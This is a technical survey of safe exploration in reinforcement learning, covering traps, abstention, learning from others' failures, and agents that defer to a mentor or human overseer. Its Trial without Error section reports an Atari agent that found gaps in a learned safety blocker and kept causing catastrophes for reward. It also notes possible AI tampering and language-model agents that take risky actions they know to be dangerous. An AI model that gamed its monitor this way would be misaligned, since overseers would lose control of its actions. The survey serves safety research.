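Their first theorem shows that one careless commitment can cost an infinite amount on average. Suppose very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance is infinite, and that committing earns $1-L\lVert x\rVert$. If the learner always commits in the first round, its expected regret is at least

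$$\mathbb{E}\big[0-(1-L\lVert x_1\rVert)\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

Each loss is finite, but large losses are too common for the average loss to be finite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every option once.

The second theorem covers cases where caution doesn't help either. Suppose a run lasts $T$ rounds and every situation is at distance $T$. In one possible world, committing always earns 1 point. In another, it earns $1-LT$. As with the two chutes, the learner can find out which world it is in only by committing. If $L = 2$ and $T = 1{,}000$, a learner that never commits loses 1,000 points in the good world, and a learner that commits even once loses at least 1,999 points in the bad one. If both worlds are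 equally likely, every algorithm loses at least 500 points on average, and this minimum grows in proportion to $T$.

Between these extremes, some situations are familiar enough to test. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows.

1. It always abstains in situations farther than about $\ln T$ from the familiar one.
2. It divides the remaining *trusted region* into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
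3. In each cube it commits and keeps an average of the results.
4. Once that average is so low that neither chance nor differences within the cube could explain it, the learner abstains in that cube for good.

For a million rounds and situations described by one number, the trusted region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 cells, each 0.01 wide. If $L = 1$, no single commitment can lose more than about 14 points, but the learner may make several errors in each of many cells. It is designed to prevent catastrophes and accepts these smaller errors. Within the trusted region, it stops only once it has shown that committing is harmful, whereas SafeOpt tries an option only once it has shown that the option is safe.

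Its expected regret is at most of order

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\;T^{\,1-1/(n+2)} \;+\; T\,\Pr\big[\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards and the probability at the end is the share of situations at distance $\ln T$ or more. The first term comes from learning inside the trusted region and the second from abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of situations, both grow more slowly than $T$. The first term gets much worse when a situation has many features. With ten numbers it grows like $T^{11/12}$, so even without the logarithms, a run 1,000 times as long would cut the average loss per round by less than half.

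Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in which extreme situations were either rare or common, and the policy either worked everywhere or failed in unfamiliar situations. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm did well in three, but did terribly when extreme situations were common and the policy failed in them. The simulations illustrate the theory under its own assumptions and do not test whether those assumptions hold in real situations.

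The model also lacks real traps. A loss of 1,000 points ruins a run of 1,000 rounds, but a long enough run can make up for it, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge.

### If the assumptions are wrong

SafeOpt and the algorithms of Murali and colleagues and of Liaw and Plaut all require a known $L$. If $L$ is set to 2 but grip can change by 4 per meter, a robot with a lower bound of 1.0 on its grip might move 0.5 m and end up with a grip of −1. A designer could set $L$ to 20 as a precaution, but the robot could then move only 5 cm at first, and if it can move only in steps of 10 cm, it would never leave its starting position.

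The learner can't simply measure $L$, because doing so would require trials that are already safe (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). Engineers may be able to derive $L$ from physics or an accurate simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a different measure of smoothness from data, with a proof of safety. It describes estimating $L$ as similarly difficult.

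SafeOpt's proof also needs that other measure. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently can't put a limit on it from what they usually know about a machine. They also found that implementations generally don't use the confidence intervals that the proof requires. The width of these intervals depends on a number $\beta$. For a 5% risk of failure, the formula in the original proof gives a $\beta$ of over 200,000 after 525 measurements with the rover's settings. Turchetta and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2, so their theorem doesn't cover their rover.

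This shortcut can be dangerous. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function that met SafeOpt's smoothness assumptions, with a slightly cautious $L$ and $\beta$ set to 2. SafeOpt made at least one unsafe choice in 2,862 of the runs. A variant in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) doesn't use $L$ and relies entirely on the confidence intervals, so it has no other protection if they are too narrow.

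Fiedler and colleagues propose judging safety using only $L$ and a limit on measurement error. If the robot's sensor shows a grip of 1.1 and is never wrong by more than 0.1, the true grip is at least 1.0. The Gaussian process then only chooses which safe option to try next, so a flaw in it can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

No value of $L$ helps at a cliff. On the original table, grip is the same everywhere up to the edge, so a robot that measures only grip would drive straight off. Turchetta and colleagues say safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge, for example if safety can change abruptly. The robot could instead measure its distance from the edge, which changes gradually, but its designer would have to know that the edge was the hazard. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no such measurement and no milder version that an agent could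 try first.

Abstaining can also do harm. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may injure the patient, although Liaw and Plaut's model would give stopping a score of 0. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that works in every state. Their own fallback policy keeps acting, but they must assume it meets the cost limit in every environment the designers consider plausible.

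### What the learner gives up

Suppose the table is too slippery between 1.25 m and 1.5 m, and most of the crumbs lie beyond. The robot will never get them, because any measurement that proved the far side safe would also prove the slippery stretch safe, and it isn't. Even a safe stretch can stop the robot. If grip there falls to 0.05 and the robot can measure it only to within 0.1, it can't show that the stretch is safe.

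Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best option it can safely reach, because they proved that no algorithm with the same information can safely do better. By this measure, the unrestricted algorithm had negative regret on their artificial functions, because it found better options that SafeOpt could not reach.

The learner may also end up with a worse policy than its safe set allows. The algorithm of Murali and colleagues averages measurements from neighboring squares, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With their settings, the guarantee allows the final policy to fall short of the best safe policy by slightly more than 0.16 points per step. The algorithm also needs more rounds than the earlier method to expand its safe set.

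Liaw and Plaut call the reward lost through abstaining the "price of caution". In their simulations with common extreme situations, about 4.6% of situations in a million-round run lie outside the trusted region. If the policy works everywhere, the learner misses about 46,000 points. The region grows so slowly with the length of the run that halving this share would take a trillion rounds. A designer could reduce the share to 0.6% by extending the region to 100 units, but with $L = 1$ a single error could then lose up to about 100 points instead of 14.

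## Can another's failure, or a simulated one, replace the learner's own?

A robot that stops short of a slippery stretch could still learn what happens there from another robot that had driven onto it. Animals learn about danger this way. In 1984 the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues let young rhesus monkeys that did not fear snakes watch their wild-reared parents react with alarm to real and toy snakes. Five of the six soon showed an intense fear of snakes, which they still had three months later.

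Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps reported a similar result in people in 2004. Their volunteers watched someone else receive electric shocks along with pictures of one face but not another. When the volunteers later saw the first face, they began to sweat slightly, about as much as people who had received the shocks themselves. In both experiments the observers saw several alarms or shocks, so the results show that a learner may not need to fail itself, but they don't show that observing one failure is enough.

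Observers also learn about some things more easily than about others. Michael Cook and Mineka showed monkeys edited videotapes in which another monkey seemed to react with terror to either a toy snake or flowers. The observers learned to fear the snake but not the flowers, much as rats link illness to a taste but not to a light.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

Most robots that learn from people copy successful demonstrations. In *Donut as I do* (2011), Grollman and Billard instead treated a person's failed attempt as an example of what not to do. Their longer article, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), describes two tasks. In one, a robot had to hit a foam block from below so that it landed standing on end. The block fell back if the robot hit it too gently and toppled over if the robot hit it too hard. In the other, the robot had to launch a ball into a basket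 with a catapult. For each task, the robot received two failed human attempts and no score.

At each moment, the program gives a low probability to the speed the person used and a higher probability to speeds around it. A graph of this distribution has a hole in the middle, like a donut. The robot stays close to the two attempts except where they differed, and there it explores more widely. On average, it needed 4.2 trials to flip the block and 6.7 to hit the basket.

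The human failures therefore reduced the robot's own failures but did not eliminate them, and Grollman and Billard restrict the method to "non-catastrophic" failures. Another version, for problems with several settings, worked poorly when only one exact combination counted as success. Its simplest form needed an average of 59 to 274,418 trials, depending on whose failed attempts it started from. Searching around the person's last attempt, without avoiding the earlier failures, worked best overall. A known failure rules out only similar combinations, which are a tiny fraction of the possibilities when there are several settings.

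Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combine failures with successes. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers what reward the expert was pursuing. It gives a weight to each feature of the behavior, such as being next to a person. Shiarlis and colleagues add a second weight,

$$w^F_k = \frac{\mu^\pi_k - \tilde\mu^F_k}{\lambda},$$

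where $\mu^\pi_k$ is how often feature $k$ occurs under the learner's current policy, $\tilde\mu^F_k$ is how often it occurred in the failed runs, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the failures count for less. Suppose the failed runs spent an average of 5 steps next to a person and the current policy spends 2. With $\lambda = 10$ the weight is −0.3, so the next policy has more reason to keep its distance.

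One test used recordings of 47 drives in which an expert steered a real robot politely around people, and of 59 failures, staged in a simulator for safety, in which the robot ran into people or followed them. The training data were demonstrations by two artificial agents built from these recordings, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Adding the failures brought the learner closer to the good agent but no farther from the bad one, because imitating the good agent was already enough to avoid the bad behavior. Failures did help the learner avoid an obstacle in a simulation where the successful runs showed only how to reach the target. A failure seems most useful when it involves a hazard that the successes leave out.

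Wu and Cao do without the expert in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* and reward an agent for behaving unlike recorded failures. Such recordings are easy to get, but an agent can behave unlike every known failure and still fail.

### What one failure leaves open

Shiarlis and colleagues point out that a failed run is ambiguous, because it may have been wrong throughout or in only one respect. A table of nine squares, each safe or deadly, shows how much this matters. Robots can also move diagonally on it.

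$$\begin{matrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\\7&8&9\end{matrix}$$

An observer can learn far less from another's failure than from its success. Suppose a robot sets out through squares 4, 5 and 6, and its owner later finds only that the trip destroyed it. With nine squares, each either safe or deadly, there were $2^9 = 512$ possible maps before the trip. The failure rules out only the 64 maps on which squares 4, 5 and 6 are all safe, leaving 448. If the robot had arrived undamaged, only those 64 maps would remain.

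A failure becomes much more useful alongside a similar success. If a second robot gets safely from square 4 to square 6 by way of square 2, then square 5 must have destroyed the first one, and 32 maps remain. The owner still doesn't know whether a slower or lighter robot could have crossed square 5.

### Inferring a failure that nobody had

An observer can sometimes reach the same conclusion without any robot being wrecked. Suppose the owner steers a robot from square 4 to square 6 by way of square 2, although the straight route through square 5 is shorter. An observer who knows that the owner always takes the shortest safe route can infer that square 5 is deadly, which leaves the same 32 maps.

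*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It generates more efficient routes that the expert could have taken and treats them as failures. In the paper's example, a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped hazard, about 33.5 million maps were possible at first. Four safe demonstrations left 256, and adding the inferred failures left three. No further demonstration could decide between these three, because every shorter route that crossed one of the two uncertain squares also crossed another square that might be unsafe.

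The expert may have had other reasons for a detour, so this method can find hazards where there are none. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that such methods typically forbid everything the expert did not do, and use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow the ban. For instance, if a cook leaves the knives alone while clearing the table but uses one to make a sandwich, knives can't be forbidden in general.

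The inferred ban also depends on the expert's abilities. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods find the states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, rather than the states in which the task has already failed. If failure means hitting a tree, the forbidden zone includes being too close to the tree to brake in time. That is a useful warning, but a car with worse brakes would need a larger zone.

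Chou and colleagues needed to know in advance where each action leads. The program in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns this from the safe demonstrations too. It slightly changes the expert's actions and predicts the results. If the expert is perfect, any changed plan that would earn more reward must break some rule, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

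When Zhang and colleagues told the program what kind of rule to look for, one demonstration was often enough. For one simulated robot, it placed a boundary at −2.98 instead of the true −3, and for another it placed the same boundary at −2.05, erring on the safe side. Without this help, the program needed far more data, though all of it was safe. In five simulated tasks, the resulting agents broke the hidden rule 35% to 97% less often than agents trained with an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe runs. In one task they still broke it in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, far too often if a single violation is catastrophic.

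### Accidents in a learned model

A learner can also have its accidents in a model of the world and ask a person to evaluate them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents one version of this approach, called ReQueST.

1. A program learns from recorded behavior to predict where each action leads.
2. It invents sequences of events (*trajectories*) of four kinds: those it is least sure how to judge, those it expects a person to judge well, those it expects a person to judge badly, and those unlike any it has shown before.
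3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program learns to predict these labels.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent uses them to plan its actions in the real environment.

Each invented trajectory $\tau$ maximizes $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures one of the four aims, $p$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory must be.

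In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the opposite corner, where it rarely came near the trap, and was then tested from a starting point close to it. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that asked only about real experience learned to recognize none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Setting $\lambda$ to zero let ReQueST ask about any point on the map. A simulated user who already knew where the trap was gave the answers, so the test shows how to learn about hazards a person already knows but doesn't show how to find unknown ones.

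Reddy and colleagues trained their model on random actions, which can cause accidents. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people explore instead. Their agent had to collect three apples on a platform in a 3D game without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the platform, and scoring the simulated video clips took another 10. When acting, the agent simulated 128 random futures of 100 steps each, chose the best, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again.

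The agent trained with ReQueST collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall, the trained agent was about as safe as it was with those recordings included. It still learned to avoid the edge because people gave low scores to images taken near it. They acknowledge that this is harder for a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because there are almost no intermediate states between a safe cup and a broken one. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help. The person also has to recognize the danger, and Rahtz and colleagues expect that future AI systems may find ways of tampering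 that people cannot recognize.

### Predicting what a click will do

Agents that operate computers can use the same approach. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model proposes several actions, a second model (the *world model*) predicts the next few steps after each, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) applies this to Microsoft Office. Its world model, trained on recorded sessions, describes in words how the screen will change, then generates an image of the next screen. Agents that compared actions this way made better decisions across a range of Office tasks.

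In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use prediction to prevent harm. They observed an agent that tried to get a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python. The change looks harmless at first, but it breaks other programs that rely on the old version, and fixing this may require reinstalling the whole system.

For each proposed action, SafePred has a language model predict both the immediate change on the screen and the effect on the rest of the task. The model then lists which written safety policies the action would violate. If every proposal is too risky, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action. Chen and colleagues ask the model for the long-term effect directly because predictions made one step at a time drift from what would really happen.

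SafePred reportedly achieved a safety score above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than safeguards that judge only the current step. One of the benchmarks, WASP, contains only immediate risks, so its results don't show that SafePred foresees delayed damage. If 2.4% of risky tasks still ended in harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 50 such tasks would be about 70%.

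Planning can make prediction errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, notes that errors accumulate over a long imagined sequence, and that a planner tends to favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly classifies 1% of dangerous shortcuts as safe. If an agent considers 100 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is classified as safe is 63%. The agent will then probably choose that shortcut, because it appears to be as safe as the slower route.

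### Who made the first error?

A model can predict a hazard only if its makers, its data or the people who label its predictions supply the information it needs. A language model can probably predict the damage from changing the main version of Python because many people have made that mistake and written about it. In the apple game, the information came from contractors who fell off the platform. The owner who steers around square 5 must have learned about it somehow. In all these cases the first error still happened, but to someone else or at an earlier time. One error can then protect many agents, as with a shared table of catastrophic actions, but it can't protect them from a hazard that nobody has met.

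The exception is a hazard that people can predict from laws they have already learned through harmless experiments. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Laboratory measurements had already established the reactions, so people could learn of the danger before the ozone layer was destroyed. But in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

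Nuclear weapons scientists have both succeeded and failed at predicting a test's dangers by calculation. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They learned of their mistake only when the bomb went off, even though it involved no new law of physics.

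## How much damage does asking a mentor prevent?

People who know about a hazard can also step in while the learner is acting. In the simplest version, a person checks every action the learner proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning three Atari games. Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

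For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly while one of the researchers checked every action. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over the checking, and the agent played on at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

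Agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level instead of moving on to the second, where it scored less. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker presumably allowed this because it looked different from the training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the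 Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. If an agent can earn more by causing a catastrophe, its ordinary search for reward will also find gaps in its shield.

### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them.

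In Pong, the reason was that further training overwrote the lesson, and the agent had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. The agent attempted about 8 catastrophes per 100 games while it was still learning, and none when the researchers switched off learning and had it always take its preferred action. Even many mistakes may therefore not prevent the next one in a network that keeps training, so Saunders and colleagues left the Blocker in place permanently.

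The method's main cost is the overseer's time:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to check one action, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of actions the person must check to see one such attempt. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 actions × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided them that well from the start, the person would have needed 110 days to collect the 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, an agent might take 100 million frames to reach them all, and watching it would take at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that other Atari games would require years of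 human time.

### Asking only when necessary

A learner that knows when it needs help can spare the mentor most of this work. Kosoy gives the agent an extra action, *delegate*, which lets the mentor act in its place while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and what the mentor might do in every state. It uses Thompson sampling, following the best policy for one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers possible and delegates if the mentor would never take that action under even one of them.

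Kosoy's two environments show why this works. Action $a$ leads to a trap in one, and action $b$ does in the other. The mentor never enters a trap, so it would never take $a$ in the first environment or $b$ in the second. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it delegates. When the mentor takes $a$, the agent can rule out the environment in which $a$ leads to a trap, and it never needs to ask again.

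If the agent plans about $h$ steps ahead, its regret is at most of order $h^{3/4}$ and it delegates about $h^{1/4}$ times. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps means a regret of about 32,000 points and about 32 delegations. But the constants in both worst-case bounds grow at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses would multiply the bounds by 1,000 or more, and the regret bound would exceed all the reward available. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and walks into a trap.

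Kosoy's mentor has to be safe, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. As long as the mentor sometimes takes the best action, the agent can learn to do better than the mentor.

Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues designed to leave exploration to a mentor, considers every computable environment instead of a short list. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers shrinks to zero. In the long run, Mentee's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would.

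Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that subtracted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Over 20 runs, it did better on average than the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

Mentee's guarantee has a serious gap, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. When Mentee is not deferring to the mentor, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward, and a mistaken belief could lead it into a trap. The guarantee compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from the same position, so Mentee still meets the guarantee after falling into a trap.

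In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that treats a very bad reward, $-L$, as possible and hands control to the mentor when the expected value of its best plan falls below a threshold. No computer can calculate this value exactly in the ideal case. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an approximate agent makes the same decision as the ideal one whenever the ideal value is more than $(L+1)b+\zeta$ from the threshold, where $b$ bounds the error in its predictions and $\zeta$ the error in its planning. With $L = 99$, $b = 0.001$ and perfect planning, this margin is 0.1. A larger $L$ requires more accurate predictions to keep the same margin. Raising the threshold by $(L+1)b$ ensures that the agent never misses a handover, but it will then hand over more often than necessary.

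### Why similarity alone is not enough

A learner could eventually ask about every state if there were finitely many, but with infinitely many it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, even a learner that does this will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case unless it keeps asking at a constant rate.

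Suppose every situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a 0.005% risk of catastrophe in the middle of the section, falling to zero at its edges. Which action is safe varies from section to section without any pattern. Similar situations carry similar risks, and a mentor who knows the safe action in every section never causes a catastrophe.

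A robot that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps, each with an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000. In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

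The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy follows the kind of rule a learner could learn in ordinary prediction, where mistakes are harmless. The learner must know the set of possible policies, and this set must have either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite *VC dimension*. In the second case, the situations must also not be too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every combination of answers. It is 1 for rules such as "slow down if grip is below some level". An opponent could still force endless mistakes by choosing situations ever closer to the unknown level, as with the drug doses. But if no narrow range of situations is too likely, situations that close to the level are rare.

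Under either assumption, as the run gets longer, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the learner's rate of asking for help approaches zero.

### Earning reward in a world with traps

A robot can avoid catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. At each step, the agent observes its situation and decides whether to ask the mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do there before the agent acts. The agent receives no other feedback, not even its rewards.

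Plaut and colleagues calculate regret by running the mentor and the agent for $T$ steps each from the same start and comparing their total rewards. If the agent takes the wrong chute at the first step, its regret is $T-1$. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this comparison includes all the harm from past errors.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. A standard learning program, which weighs the policies that the mentor might have, proposes an action.
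2. The agent looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose this same action. If there is one within a distance $\varepsilon$, it follows the proposal.
3. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.
4. It also asks at random on about $k$ of the $T$ steps, and the learning program updates its weights from these answers.

The proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The proof starts with a program that receives the right answer after every round. If such a program makes $M$ mistakes in $k$ rounds, a program that asks at random on $k$ of $T$ steps makes at most about $M \times T/k$ mistakes.

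The next reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent follows its own proposal only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. Under the local generalization assumption, reusing the mentor's action from that situation adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.

The last reduction turns the bound on risk into a bound on regret. If the total added risk is $R$, regret is at most about $T \times R$, because a catastrophe can reduce reward by up to a point on every step. A robot that never moved would avoid falling but earn little reward. The guarantee covers reward too because the algorithm uses neither rewards nor any definition of catastrophe, so the guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One such definition might be "ending up where there are no crumbs". The robot therefore has to reach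 good places nearly as often as the mentor does.

Suppose a single number describes each situation, $T$ is a million and $L$ is 1. The algorithm sets $k$ to about 32,000 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about $T/k$ = 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk. The total is about 0.03, so regret is at most about 32,000 points.

In general, if $n$ numbers describe each situation, both regret and the number of questions are at most of order

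$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per situation ($n$) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Share in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% | 90% |

The share always shrinks as the run gets longer, but for ten numbers, the run must be about 4 million times as long to halve the share. The regret bound also includes a factor of about $\ln T$, which is 14 here and raises the bound for one number to over 400,000 points. For ten numbers, the bound exceeds the million points available, so it guarantees nothing at this length.

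The exponent is so close to 1 because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Covering a line to within 0.1 takes about 10 answers, but covering a ten-dimensional space takes about 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded demonstrations, which could considerably reduce the number of questions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is valuable because it shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in a world with traps, which nobody had proved before for infinitely many states.

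### When the mentor is wrong, slow or at risk

The learner is only as safe as its mentor. If the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had advised a robot on how far away to keep ships, they would have passed on their mistake about lithium-7. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

The theory also assumes that the mentor has a good answer in every situation, including some that only the learner would get into. For example, an experienced driver who takes over a learner's skidding car may never have been in such a skid.

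The mentor must also answer in time. Checking an action in Pong took 0.8 seconds on average, and a car at 100 km/h travels 22 meters in that time. Saunders and colleagues could slow down the game, which isn't possible with traffic. If an action can wait, the learner can hold it back until somebody has reviewed it, but there may still be too many questions to answer. At one minute per answer, 32,000 questions would take 22 days of nonstop work, and 534,000 would take a year.

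None of these bounds include harm to the mentor. One example from Plaut and colleagues is a backup driver in a self-driving car, who would be in the crash if the car asked for help too late. When Kosoy's agent or Mentee defers, the mentor acts in the real environment. If the hazard is new to the mentor too, the mentor makes the first error.

Finally, the learner has to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$, but it must measure distances between situations perfectly, in a way that reflects their risks. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. The Blocker's failure at the top of the Road Runner screen shows what can happen without one. A learner that recognizes an unfamiliar situation but has nobody to ask can only abstain, as in the model of Liaw and Plaut.

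### Calling for help after an error

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table that only a person can put back. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize when the robot is already stuck. The robot then calls a person, so nobody has to watch it the whole time.

When the person arrives, they reset the scene and label the robot's recent states as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the moment when the robot got stuck. They can find it among 100,000 states with about 17 labels by checking the middle of the remaining range each time. The robot learns to avoid irreversible states because PAINT scores them below the worst ordinary reward.

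In two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the robot needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many on difficult tasks like these. Needing fewer resets saves a lot of supervision, but even a correct call for help comes only after an error, which is too late if the object breaks when it hits the floor. The classifier may also miss a kind of irreversible state that first appears late in training, leaving the robot stuck for a long time without calling.

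### Do language-model agents ask?

An agent built on a language model can usually ask its user, but it first has to notice that it should. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) compared what such agents knew with what they did. When asked directly whether an action was dangerous, such as running a command that deletes every file on a computer, they answered correctly more than 98% of the time. Their performance was over 23% lower when they had to spot the same risks in a record of actions. When acting themselves, they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time. The study's own safety system reduced risky actions by 55.3%, which still left almost half of them.

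An agent that notices a risk still has to decide whether to ask about it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes this as weighing the cost of a wrong action against the cost of a person's time. If a wrong action costs $1,000 and a person's check costs $5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.5%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time but estimates its error rate at 0.1% would never ask. The study found that language models misjudge their own accuracy and that their willingness to escalate varies greatly between models. It recommends measuring this for each model before deployment.

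The more harmful the possible error, the smaller the probabilities the agent has to judge correctly. If the wrong action costs $10 million, paying $5 to check with a mentor is worthwhile once the risk reaches 1 in 2 million, and no agent can learn to estimate such a risk from its own errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a regret bound for a weaker model that can defer to a stronger one, but the bound depends on how accurately the weaker model estimates its chance of success. Whether current models are accurate enough is an open question.

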